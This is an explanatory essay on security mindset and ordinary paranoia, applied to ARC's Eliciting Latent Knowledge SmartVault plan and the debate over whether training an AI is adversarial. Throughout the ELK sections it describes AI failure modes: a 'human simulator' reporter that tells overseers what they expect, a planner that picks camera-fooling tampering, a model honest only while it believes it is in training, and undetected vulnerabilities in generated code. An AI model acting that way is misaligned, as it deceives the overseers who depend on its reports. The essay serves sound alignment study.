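# Security mindset and ordinary paranoia as skills for criticising AI alignment proposals

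## What separates security mindset from ordinary paranoia?

Security mindset is a term from computer security for the habit of looking at a system and noticing how someone could make it fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the term to AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that do what their designers intend. He divided it into an easier half, which he called ordinary paranoia, and a harder half, called deep security. Ordinary paranoia means imagining particular attacks or failures and adding a measure against each. Deep security means finding the assumptions that a claim of safety depends on and removing the need for them.

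Alignment researchers criticise many proposals for systems that do not yet exist. Yudkowsky worries that people learn ordinary paranoia, the easier half of the skill, without learning security mindset, and so overestimate their safety. A critic with only ordinary paranoia might point out six flaws in a plan, see the proposer fix all six, and be satisfied with a plan that still fails.

### Schneier's ants

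Discussions of security mindset usually start with *The Security Mindset* (2008), an essay by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. Schneier recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. Instead of ants, the box held a card on which the buyer wrote an address, and the manufacturer would post the ants there. His friend was surprised that ants could travel by mail, while Schneier was interested that the company would send live ants to any address he wrote down. His other example is SmartWater, a liquid carrying an identifier unique to its owner, who paints it on valuables to prove ownership. Schneier thought it a better idea to paint it on somebody else's valuables and then call the police.

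In both cases the designers assumed that customers would share their purposes. They expected whoever filled in the card to want ants, and whoever held the brush to own the jewellery. Schneier keeps the system the same but imagines a different person using it. He says that good engineers think about how to make things work, while people with the security mindset think about how to make them fail. He considers thinking about failure unnatural for most people, including engineers, and suspects that it is hard to teach.

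Schneier's definition of the security mindset requires noticing a security arrangement and then questioning it, and he leaves the rest to expertise in the particular field. The definition therefore gives a reader no way to tell a good repair from a bad one. In an early post, *AI Risk and the Security Mindset*, MIRI adopted his definition whole and complained that people writing about machine ethics kept asking how a solution would work. Yudkowsky's later addition concerns what a person does once a flaw has been found.

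### Three grades

Yudkowsky drew the distinction in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional conversation that MIRI published in November 2017. The speakers are Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable Internet, and Coral, a computer security professional who mostly expresses Yudkowsky's own views. Together they sort people into three grades.

The "happy innocent" is at the bottom. He pictures the system working and cannot picture it failing, even when somebody asks him to. He typically produces something like the home-made cipher that Coral calls Fast XOR, which repeats a password until it is as long as the data and then combines the two bit by bit. Codebreakers can undo this easily. Asked what might go wrong, the inventor may reply that a user who loses the password will never see the data again, because the encryption is so strong. In the sequel, MIRI's *Security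 Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky illustrates the type with Mr. Topaz, whose company is building drones that fly about buying and selling goods. When Amber worries that somebody might fool the drones into handing out money, he doesn't address what the drones might do and says only that of course the company isn't going to program them to give money to just anyone.

An ordinary paranoid can imagine being an enemy who wants to break the cipher. He invents attacks, some of them very clever, and blocks each one. Coral considers this skill indispensable but beyond many people. Some paranoids are better at it than others, devising more inventive and workable attacks, and she gives the ants and the SmartWater as examples of that talent. Asking colleagues to attack the design is also ordinary paranoia.

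The person with deep security does all of this and also treats their own reasoning as something that can break. Yudkowsky calls that reasoning the safety story, meaning the chain of inferences and factual assumptions that should show why the system is safe. The ordinary paranoid moves from one imagined attack to the next, while someone with deep security asks which element of the story might be wrong. They also prefer a design with a shorter story, and Coral cites a proverb that the one gear certain never to fail is the gear left out of the design.

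### The password file

Her worked example is a computer that has to check passwords. The simplest method is to keep a file of usernames and passwords, but an attacker who reads the file can then log in to every account.

An ordinary paranoid foresees that someone unauthorised might read the file, and hides it in a special area of the disk. The case for the system's safety now relies on the assumption that nobody unauthorised can read this area. Coral dislikes having to believe that. The special code protecting it gets little use, so it probably has more bugs than the rest, and there may be some route to the disk that bypasses it.

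Amber proposes to encrypt the file and hide the key somewhere else, so that a thief has to steal two things. But the computer must decrypt the file whenever somebody logs in, so the key is on the machine too, and now the key needs protecting instead of the file. The machine also routinely reconstructs passwords, so an attacker only needs to get it to do so at the wrong moment.

Amber feels that hiding seven keys in seven places would be silly, but can't say why. Coral answers that the chance of getting the seventh key is not independent of the chance of getting the first two. As an invented example, suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding any given key, and there is a 5 per cent chance of a bug that lets him read the disk directly. The risk that he gets every key is about 15 per cent with one key, 6 per cent with two and 5 per cent with seven. Adding more keys won't bring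 it below 5 per cent, because the bug exposes all of them at once. If there were no such bug and the seven keys failed independently, the risk would be one in ten million. In practice, adding keys may well increase the risk, since each hiding place needs its own code, which may contain the bug.

Extra machinery has backfired like this in practice. In *AI safety mindset* (2017), a page for the Arbital wiki, Yudkowsky describes the German Enigma cipher machine, which passed each letter through three rotating wheels. Its makers added a reflector that sent the letter back through all three to scramble it further. As a side effect, no letter could ever be encrypted as itself, which was extremely useful to codebreakers.

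The deeper solution is to store a one-way hash of each password. This is the output of a function that is easy to compute but that nobody knows a practical way to reverse. At login, the computer hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored value. An attacker who reads the file gets nothing that the login screen will accept, so safety no longer depends on the assumption that nobody unauthorised can read the file. Nor does it depend on preventing someone from tricking the machine into decrypting the file, because the machine no longer has the means. Coral still keeps the file unreadable as a second line of defence, in case the hash function has a secret weakness. She also salts the hashes (mixes a random value into each password before hashing it) to protect users who chose weak passwords.

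The rest of the argument concerns guessing, and Yudkowsky wants it written as neutral statements of fact, because "Nobody can guess the password" only restates the hope. The statements are that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, making it as hard to guess as one of 2^50 equally likely strings, and that no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. The limit on tries rests on three beliefs: the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, the attacker gives up within a month, and he opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. These figures are consistent, since a month of seconds times 300,000 is about 800 billion tries. A full trillion tries against 50 bits would succeed roughly one time in a thousand.

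Writing the story out this way also exposes a gap. The limit of one try per second applies only to guesses through the login screen, so an attacker who has copied the file of hashes can guess as fast as his hardware allows. Hashing was meant to protect passwords in exactly that situation. In a comment on LessWrong, the discussion site that also carries *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a former security consultant estimates that offline guessing will get any password below about 45 bits and says that anyone below 80 should feel uncomfortable. So users with strong passwords no longer depend on the file staying secret, but other users still do. The same commenter sketches a login protocol in which the server never receives the password. This removes an assumption that Coral mentions but keeps, that nobody reads the machine's memory while a user logs in.

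Redundancy can still be useful. Another comment under *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* cites Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a key into shares for different trustees, so that a thief must reach most or all of them. The commenter counts this as true deep security, which seems right because the designer has worked to make the trustees independent of one another. Coral also accepts fallbacks if they don't make the system harder to understand, but she wants them to back up one main defence that should hold on its own.

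### Harmless failures

Schneier names no harm that misdirected ants would do. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, took up this question in Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* (2008), the day after the essay appeared on Schneier's blog. Felten calls a failure harmless when it lets an adversary cause an odd outcome that does no direct damage. Security people find such failures irritating and want to eliminate them, because a clever adversary can often combine several into something dangerous.

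His example is an e-mail address. Companies that send automatic mail and want no answer often put a made-up sender in the "From" field, such as donotreply@donotreply.com. But Consumerist reported that the domain was real and belonged to Chet Faliszek, a Seattle programmer who had registered it seven years earlier. He received people's replies, as well as the automatic notices that mail servers send when they can't deliver a message, some of which included the original message. Through these e-mails he received bank account statements and information about military bases in Iraq. He had mostly given up warning the companies because they kept threatening to sue him.

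Felten reasons that the senders knew they didn't control the domain and must have thought of any mail going there as harmless. They had two ways to stay out of trouble. They could have thought carefully about what might arrive at the address and realised that some of it was dangerous, or they could have avoided the situation without working out the danger at all. "The first way protects you if you're clever; the second way always protects you." "Always" is a little strong for a measure that removes a single failure. Still, the second way asks much less of the person using it. It was also cheap: a commenter on the Princeton CITP post is surprised at how few people know RFC 2606, an Internet standard that reserves certain domain names so that nobody can own them. (Another commenter doubts that the senders had classed the mail as harmless. More likely, he thinks, it never occurred to them that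 anyone would reply. That would make them happy innocents.)

Yudkowsky reuses the example but gives a different reason for caring about it. Felten worries that someone might use the anomaly as part of a future attack, while Yudkowsky's character Coral treats it as evidence already. The belief that "those bounce messages go nowhere" turned out to be false, so other beliefs from the same source may be false too. She cites OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers treat any bug that could crash the machine as a critical security hole. An ordinary paranoid first wants to see that an attacker can use the crash to steal data. Someone with a deep security mindset takes the crash itself as sufficient reason for concern, because it shows that some code doesn't behave as its developers believe, and the argument that the system was safe depended on those beliefs.

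This way of working takes a lot of effort. Coral says that OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what Ubuntu, a popular rival, can do, because its developers could never review that much code. In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky accepts that fixing every exotic fault may be a poor use of effort for a word processor, and reserves the practice for space probes, reactor controls and advanced AI. *The Security Mindset and Threat Modeling*, a course page, has students consider how the mindset can turn into seeing the strangest risks everywhere, and presents threat modelling, or working out who might attack what, as a way to keep it in check. Coral would object that ranking dangers by likelihood requires a model of the system, and the anomaly is a reason to distrust that model.

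### Whose distinction is it?

Yudkowsky presents the two-part split as his own. When Amber suggests that Coral has stolen Schneier's term for a new idea, Coral replies that security professionals already use "security mindset" to include not relying on one's own cleverness. She says the only new part is treating ordinary paranoia as a separate, intermediate skill. She accepts "deep security" as the name for the rest, without much enthusiasm.

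The record supports her on the content. Felten ended his post by advising readers not to rely too much on their own cleverness. In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, the security engineer Marcus Ranum mocked "Enumerating Badness", the practice of listing known attacks and blocking each one. He wrote that it had been workable when there were 15 well-known ways into a network. However, the LessWrong post *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* includes the complaint that the site uses the term in a non-standard way, since computer security gives credit for a failure only when somebody can demonstrate it.

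It is harder to say whether ordinary paranoia and deep security are two kinds of thinking or two parts of one scale. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Amber says that Coral's solutions just look cleverer than her own. Coral concedes that real-world categories are often fuzzy, but she suspects that whoever first required passwords to mix capitals, digits and punctuation was reasoning differently from whoever thought of measuring a password's entropy. A LessWrong commenter who had taken a security course is unconvinced. He suggests that programmers check for punctuation because that is much easier to code than a measure of entropy. He adds that exam marks in his course had a single peak, whereas an all-or-nothing talent should have produced two. One class's marks are weak evidence, particularly if the exam didn't test deep security, but Coral's guess is no stronger, and the dialogue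 contains no better evidence.

The distinction is easier to defend when applied to repairs than to people. A patch blocks one failure but leaves its cause in place, so the argument that the system is safe gets no shorter. Hashing the passwords removes an assumption from that argument. Some judgement is still necessary, because hashing adds the assumption that nobody can run the function backwards, and Coral herself says that two true assumptions are better than one false one. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, points out in a LessWrong wiki entry, *Security Mindset* (2022), that people can go on finding and patching flaws forever, whereas a secure system needs a positive argument that uses few assumptions, each of them very certain, and ends in a guarantee worth having. Demski thinks that constructing such an argument takes a different mindset from finding holes.

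### Search, with or without an enemy

Amber supposes that security is difficult because the programmer faces an adversary who may be smarter. Coral says this is almost right, but that the adversary matters less than the optimization, and she gives figures.

A program that accepts one kilobyte of input, or 8,000 bits, has 2^8000 possible inputs, which is about 10^2400. Suppose that 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, and that a billion inputs arrive every second. If they arrive without regard to which ones are bad, each has one chance in 10^2300 of causing a failure, and the first failure should come after about 10^2291 seconds. The universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Random testing will never find the fault, and no ordinary user will ever encounter it.

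Yet 10^100 bad inputs is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a search for them doesn't have to sample at random. A search that could discard half of the remaining candidates at every step, while keeping the bad ones, would be left with only bad inputs after about 7,600 steps. An attacker who understands the code may find one sooner.

A commenter on the Princeton CITP post gives a more everyday example. Some document formats mark the start and end of an attachment with a string of 32 random bytes. Programmers don't check whether the same string occurs inside the attachment, because it never will by chance. But if the program builds the string from the machine's identifier, the time of day and a counter, somebody who knows those can predict the string and plant it in a file. The commenter puts the chance of a collision in that case at at least one in a hundred.

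The same arithmetic applies to any optimizing search, meaning any process that picks among many possibilities for a high score on some measure. Attackers do this, but so do training algorithms and planners, so an idea about burglars and spies can also apply to an AI system. In the sequel, the MIRI dialogue about the drones, Coral speaks of "strong external or internal optimization pressures". In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky grants that the AI will not be an adversary at all if everything goes right. He still expects a similar strain on the designer, because a system that searches hard for ways to score well may reach states that nobody had pictured.

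He also states the difference in logical form there. A bridge engineer has to find a design that stands up (∃ design), while a security engineer has to find a design that defeats every attack within the opponents' reach (∃ design ∀ attack). Surviving a thousand attacks is some evidence that every attack will fail, but it doesn't prove it. If a system has no bad states, the opponent's intelligence is irrelevant, which is why Coral would rather remove bad states than bet on nobody finding them.

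A critic can therefore ask two questions about a design. "What would a search find?" starts from the space of possibilities and whatever does the selecting, while "Which assumption could be false?" starts from the safety story. They overlap a good deal, since search turns a slightly false assumption into a disaster, but either can reveal a flaw that the other misses. With SmartWater, a critic could check every statement on the label, confirm that the identifier is unique and belongs to one registered owner, and find nothing false. The inference from "marked" to "owned" was never written down, so noticing it takes someone looking for the most profitable use of the bottle. With the donotreply address, the second question works better. A programmer asked what an attacker would do with it might think of nothing very likely and move on to more urgent problems. If asked whether he knew where the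 mail went, he would have had to say no.

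## How does each way of thinking criticise the same alignment proposal?

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that Paul Christiano leads, published a training plan and showed how it could fail. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is about how to get an AI system to report what it knows about events that its overseers can't see, a problem researchers call ELK. The plan is ARC's baseline, the approach most people would try first, and it is simple enough to review at each of Yudkowsky's three grades.

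### The vault and its reporter

ARC imagines a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. It has a camera and many moving parts, which an AI system operates because the owner doesn't know how to operate them together. One component, the predictor, takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. A planner evaluates many sequences, scores each predicted video by how good it would look to a human, and carries out the sequence with the highest score.

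Some plans look good on camera but are terrible. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, and another might tamper with the camera. Since the predictor got the video right, it must in some sense have computed that a fake would be on the pedestal. ARC therefore adds a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answers are honest, humans can reject a tampering plan without understanding how the tampering works.

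The baseline strategy trains the reporter only on questions that humans can answer with confidence. A weak AI operates the vault, so any tampering is clumsy and obvious. Humans watch and label what happened, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match their labels. The reporter is then meant to keep answering correctly when a much stronger AI runs the vault and humans can no longer tell what happened. This could work because the predictor already has to model the situation, and the most natural way to answer a question may be to translate that model into words.

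### Three reviews

A happy innocent tests the reporter on new questions of the same kind. Suppose the reporter gets all 1,000 right. He concludes that it is honest, and if pressed for a possible failure, he suggests that it may need more training data. His test has some value, because a reporter that failed it would be useless, but it only includes questions that a human could answer without the reporter.

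An ordinary paranoid thinks about thieves and adds defences against them. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. The paranoid adds a second camera to watch the first, then a scale under the pedestal, then a security expert to harden the whole network. Christiano and colleagues agree that many independent sensors are a good idea but refuse to rely on them. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat the sensors, and they dislike that the owner would have to keep buying more to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

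The problem resembles the one with the seven hidden keys. Sensors that fail independently give good protection against accidents, but the planner selects plans by what the sensors show, so a plan that fools all six scores as well as one that keeps the diamond safe. The reporter still learns to match a human's answers, except that the human is now watching six instruments instead of one camera.

The deeper critic writes down the claims that the safety argument depends on: the predictor has information about where the diamond is, the reporter can read that information, the human labels are correct, and a reporter that matches the labels on easy questions will answer hard questions honestly. She can see that the last claim is weak without inventing a thief, because two different reporters would match the labels.

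ARC calls one of them the direct translator. It converts the predictor's internal variables into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and checks whether its location counts as "inside the vault". The other is the human simulator, which ignores most of what the predictor has worked out. It calculates what a human would conclude from the actions and the predicted video, and gives that as its answer.

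| What happens | What a human would believe | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | It is there | No | Yes |

The training set contains only situations like the top two rows, where both reporters answer correctly and have identical loss (the error score that training tries to reduce). ARC says it isn't obvious which one training would find. Adding a situation from the bottom row can't help, because the human would label it "Yes" and so penalise the truthful answer.

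Because of mistakes of that kind, the simulator scores higher than the direct translator instead of tying with it. Suppose 20 labels out of 10,000 are wrong because a human was fooled. The direct translator agrees with 99.8 per cent of the labels, while a perfect simulator agrees with all of them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result. If the evaluator's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, any system that keeps earning the best possible score as conditions change will be the simulator. A careful team that adjusts its reporter until it matches every label may therefore be making it worse.

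A deeper critic could also object to the planner. In the MIRI dialogue, Yudkowsky says that an AI system should never run a search that will hurt its owner if the search finds something. The vault's planner runs such a search, since it looks for whatever looks good on camera and does harm if a tampering plan exists. ARC also considers ruling out such planners, but worries that they may be so effective that somebody will build them anyway. It would rather keep the planner and use honest answers to take away the reward for tampering. Yudkowsky and ARC disagree about which assumption to remove, and the choice depends partly on what competitors will do, which nobody can learn from the design.

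### What tests find and what a search finds

The paranoid may reply that a plan able to fool every sensor must be extremely rare. Suppose the probability p that a candidate plan does so is one in a million. The chance that at least one of n independently drawn plans fools every sensor is then 1 − (1 − p)^n, or roughly 1 − e^(−pn) because p is small.

For a tester who tries 1,000 plans at random, pn = 0.001, so he has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure and will almost certainly report none. A planner that considers 10 million candidates has pn = 10, which means it encounters ten failures on average and has about a 99.995 per cent chance of encountering at least one.

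The planner then keeps whichever candidate scores best. Suppose, for illustration, that the best honest defence leaves a 1 per cent chance that the camera will show an empty pedestal, while a plan that plays the camera a recording leaves no chance. The planner picks the recording. Although failures make up only a millionth of the candidates, they make up nearly all of the plans the vault carries out.

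A clean test also says less about p than it seems to. If three plans in every thousand were bad, a run of 1,000 random tests would still come out clean about 5 per cent of the time, so the tester can't comfortably rule that rate out. At that rate the planner's 10 million candidates would include 30,000 bad ones. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure, he would need about 3 million tests. (All this treats the planner as drawing candidates at random and keeping the best. One that builds on promising candidates could reach a bad plan sooner, and one confined to familiar plans might never reach it.)

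AI developers face a milder form of the problem because their products have so many users that rare failures can appear even if nothing is selecting for them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may behave well in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information somewhere in billions of requests. They try to forecast such failures from the queries that come closest to causing them, and report success across up to a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) warns that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The formula gives it about a 10 per cent chance.

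Selection widens the gap between tests and reality, and the classic evidence comes from image recognition. For years researchers proposed defences against small changes to a picture that cause a classifier to mislabel it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around all thirteen published defences they examined. Nearly all the designers had tried attacks meant for their own defence, but they had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without rethinking it for the new one. They were ordinary paranoids who had done roughly what the field asked of them, and their results still overstated how robust the defences were. The problem persists in newer work, and according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no defence yet offers a satisfactory combination of scalability, provable guarantees and practical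 robustness. Language models show the same pattern. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that a guard which kept a fixed attack's success rate near zero failed in about a third of episodes once the attacker could adapt.

### Builder and breaker

ARC describes its method as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who looks for a counterexample. The breaker first describes a situation, including how the predictor and the human each reason. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead. The builder may then argue that the breaker's situation is implausible or contradicts itself. If that fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

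In the counterexample that defeats the baseline, the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. Christiano and colleagues admit that no real system will be so tidy, but they accept the counterexample because it is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, and they want strategies that work however far models scale. They count an answer as a failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is plainly wrong, and the model knows better. A vault AI meets all three conditions if it predicts that the camera will show a diamond because it is about to install a fake, and then says that the diamond is safe.

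In the later rounds, the builder keeps making progress without removing the difficulty. Suppose a trusted human operates the vault, tries to fool a colleague who is watching, and labels the results himself. There might be a hundred software vulnerabilities that a human could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks only 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer now gives the wrong answer, so training will penalise it.

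The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough human, who checks all hundred. This reporter matches the operator's labels but would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. The builder next gives the humans AI assistants to extend their knowledge. The breaker points out that training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire some knowledge than any process humans can follow, even with help, so the predictor could still know things the assisted humans don't. The bad reporter then simulates the best-informed human that the available resources can produce. Each change is a patch that defeats one version of the simulator, but the labels still come from what some human can work out.

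The builder wants the kind of argument that Abram Demski asked for in his wiki entry, which leads from a few very plausible assumptions to a meaningful guarantee. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, he adds that the argument should state its assumptions clearly and that every step should be sound. The baseline does badly by this standard. There may be a sound argument that "the reporter matches human labels on easy questions", but that guarantee is worth very little. The more useful conclusion, that "the reporter will reveal hidden tampering", doesn't follow.

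Demski asks the breaker to use plausible counterexamples to show that stated assumptions are implausible, and to find holes in the argument by describing cases where every assumption holds and the outcome is still bad. The human simulator can serve either purpose, depending on how much the builder has written down. If the builder never said how the reporter would behave on hard questions, the simulator reveals a hole. Adding the assumption that "a reporter that is right on easy questions will be honest on hard ones" closes the hole and makes the weak point visible, but the simulator is then evidence against that assumption.

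He also wants counterexamples to rule out as many similar plans as possible. The photograph over the lens rules out only a vault with one unguarded camera, and the builder can fix that quickly. The human simulator threatens every plan that trains a system on human feedback, because feedback that fits the intended behaviour also fits a system that accurately models the person giving it. Finding one problem as general as the simulator is therefore probably more useful than finding six as specific as the photograph. Demski takes it as a good sign when the breaker can offer only fiddly technical objections, since this suggests that the informal plan has survived the broad ones.

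People easily mistake a breaker's claims for forecasts. Demski's example is wireheading, in which an AI system takes control of its own reward signal. Somebody reading the literature might conclude that researchers are sure that systems trained on rewards will do this. The actual claim is that the rewards can't rule it out. If a plan depended on the system wireheading, a good breaker would ask what happens if it doesn't. Demski also allows the builder to argue for a probable conclusion instead of a certain one, provided that the argument says which counterexamples it treats as unlikely. The breaker can respond that one unlikely counterexample points to many more, which together are too likely to ignore. (A commenter objects that this style of reasoning pushes researchers towards contorted plans and away from the most promising ones.)

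To include redundancy in the scheme, Demski suggests counting how many assumptions can fail before the conclusion does. If there are three assumptions and three arguments, each relying on a different two, any one assumption can be false and one argument will still hold. Six cameras don't give the vault this kind of margin, because every argument based on them assumes that the instruments show what actually happened. Demski also warns that accepting weak arguments can easily inflate the count.

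### From "honest enough" to neutral facts

The neutral statements about passwords come from an exercise Yudkowsky offers for exposing assumptions, although Coral says in the MIRI dialogue that the exercise probably won't work. Someone doing the exercise writes down the safety story without mentioning what he wants to happen, checks that it includes all the factual assumptions, and then asks whether he believes them.

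Amber finds it surprisingly difficult to state her assumptions without including her wishes. She believes that an attacker will fail because the password is "too hard to guess". Coral objects that "too hard" describes what Amber wants, so Amber tries "high-enough entropy" and then "sufficient entropy", which express the same wish. Coral wants figures for the entropy and the number of tries, which somebody with no stake in the system could check. She puts "I believe" in front of each statement to make the writer consider whether it is true. Sometimes it is, and she doesn't want a mere show of doubt.

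Applied to the reporter, the exercise might begin with "The reporter is honest enough to warn us about tampering." "Enough" has to go for the same reason as before. "Honest" has to go too, because it names the result that the builder is hoping for. A more neutral version could read:

- I believe that the human labels match the facts for at least 99.99 per cent of the training questions, and that the errors follow no pattern a network could learn.
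- I believe that the predictor's internal variables differ between a plan that removes the diamond and a plan that leaves it there, even when the two predicted videos are identical.
- I believe that training will reach only reporters whose answers change when those variables change and the video stays the same.

An auditor could test the first statement on a sample, at least for questions where better evidence turns up later. Experiments on existing models give the second some support. The third is doubtful because the training set doesn't contain two situations that look the same to the human but have different correct labels, so nothing in it favours a reporter that can tell them apart. This problem is fairly obvious in the neutral wording, but the phrase "honest enough" made it hard to notice.

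To justify the third statement, the builder needs something other than the labels that favours the translator. Christiano and colleagues try several penalties, each of which depends on a further factual claim. A penalty on complexity works only if the translator is simpler than the simulator. The translator might be simpler because it needs only a kind of dictionary, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the simulator's size, H, depends only on the human, while the translator's size, T(N), can grow with the number N of variables in the predictor. ARC sees no obvious limit on how large T(N) could become, so it could exceed H, and the penalty would then favour the simulator.

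Another penalty applies to reporters that wait for the predictor's final output. The translator should be able to answer as soon as the predictor has computed where the diamond is, whereas the simulator seems to need the finished video. This assumes that the predictor computes the facts before it computes what the human will believe. The breaker describes a robber who first rigs the camera to show a diamond whatever happens, then decides whether to steal the real one. The predictor can then compute what the human will believe before it computes whether the theft happens, so a reporter can avoid the penalty by answering "It's there" early, even if the diamond is then stolen.

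A penalty on computing time does better. The translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to reason through the human's view of the world for each question. Whether the translator therefore uses less computing time depends on how hard the training questions are. ARC couldn't rule out that some set of questions would make the penalty work, and left this for further research. A builder who had written only that the penalty "encourages honesty" wouldn't have known to investigate the training questions.

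Yudkowsky tried the exercise on AI. He wanted to replace "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" with a claim about which settings of a neural network a given training process can reach, and what those settings have in common. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system with broad human-level abilities or better.) By his account, the draft still contained too much language about goals. When applied to a password, the exercise ends in numbers an engineer can look up, but for a trained network it currently ends in an unanswered question about what training produces.

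### Where work on ELK stands in 2026

ARC hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard, and it held a prize contest for proposals. Nobody has published a solution that meets ARC's worst-case standard, but researchers have made more progress on explaining the difficulty.

Friedl and colleagues turned the argument about the two reporters into a theorem. They consider training strategies that judge a system only by its behaviour and are indifferent between systems that perform equally well. They prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions, such a strategy may produce a system that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. The theorem gives no probability for this, so honest systems could still be the usual outcome. Friedl and colleagues offer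 no solution, but their theorem does not cover strategies that look inside the system, as ARC's penalties were meant to do. The proof also assumes that the humans and the AI divide the world into the same variables, an assumption that ARC's own harder cases drop.

Experiments have mostly tested whether models contain knowledge that they don't express. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes work on "quirky" language models, which researchers trained to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name Bob appeared. Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could often recover the correct answer from the middle layers regardless of the model's output. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) concludes from several lines of work that relevant knowledge is often present before a model's outputs reliably express it. This supports the second statement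 in the reporter's safety story, at least for current models and for facts that the experimenters already knew.

It doesn't show that a probe detects the truth rather than what somebody expects to hear. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separated the two in tests on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on one ordinary kind of true and false statement worked on other ordinary kinds, but did poorly on lies that involved flattering the user or reversing what the user expected. A probe trained on all the kinds did well on all of them. This is encouraging where researchers can supply examples in which truth and expectation differ, but the vault's owner can't supply them for the thefts that matter most.

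The labels may need to match what the model believes as well as the facts. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training models to admit whether their earlier answers were true. The researchers chose difficult questions on which a model consistently gave the same wrong answer. The honesty mostly failed to carry over to other situations when the training admissions matched the facts but contradicted the model's belief, and much of that carry-over returned when the admissions matched the mistaken belief instead. Assuming that the labels are correct therefore helps a builder less than it seems to, because a correct label can still teach a model to say something it doesn't believe.

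ARC has moved to a more general problem. A copy of its website text on Longterm Wiki describes mechanistic explanation as the most promising approach to the agenda in the ELK report. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026, explains that researchers would find out in mechanical detail why a network behaves well in training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and change the training accordingly. He hopes to catch failures such as a model that tells the truth only while it believes it is in training.

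The plan depends on a neural network's behaviour having a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. It also depends on that explanation being not much harder to find than the network was to train, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

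## Is this the right skill for an alignment critic?

The human simulator is a serious objection to ARC's plan only if training a neural network resembles a security problem. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who in 2023 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5 per cent, thinks it doesn't. He takes security mindset to be the view that intuitions from computer security are a good guide to which alignment research will be difficult or valuable, and sees little reason to believe it.

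Pope argues that most human work isn't like computer security, and that more people would have learned security mindset if it were useful across many fields. The second argument is weak if Schneier is right that the habit is unnatural and hard to teach. Pope also distrusts intuitions borrowed from any other field, including the rocket science that Yudkowsky often cites, because machine learning keeps surprising the people who work in it. He thinks security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children, the one case in which people already give good values to a general intelligence.

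Pope's main reason is that no attacker is working against the training method. If a defence blocks 99 per cent of new attacks on a computer, attackers switch to the other 1 per cent, and the defence soon blocks almost nothing. But suppose a training method gives an AI acceptable values 99 times out of 100. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's settings to reduce its error, won't look for a way around the method. The method will work just as well next time, and Pope considers it very close to a full solution.

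He accepts that users attack AI systems after release, and that a misaligned AI would be an adversary. But that AI doesn't exist until training produces it, so researchers trying not to produce it aren't yet facing an opponent. He also doesn't ask for perfect robustness, since starvation or extreme pain could make any human act badly. He cares that people try to avoid such situations.

### Selection without an enemy

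Yudkowsky answers that selection causes the trouble, whether or not an enemy does the selecting. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* supports him with an experiment by the biologist Michael Wade, who repeatedly selected insect populations for having few adults. Some populations became less fertile, as one might expect, and others matured more slowly, but some ate more of their own eggs and larvae. Nothing in the experiment was working against Wade, but he had selected for a low number of adults, and there were several ways to reach it.

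The post applies the same reasoning to a system that writes software. Its developer rewards good performance and penalises every vulnerability he finds. If the system writes a vulnerability that he can't detect, it receives the full reward, and training reinforces whatever produced it. A developer whose assumptions are true has nothing to fear from a better learner. If they are false, he would be safer with a worse one, and the post calls this conflict adversarial. (A commenter objects that false assumptions can also wreck a nuclear reactor, which learns nothing.)

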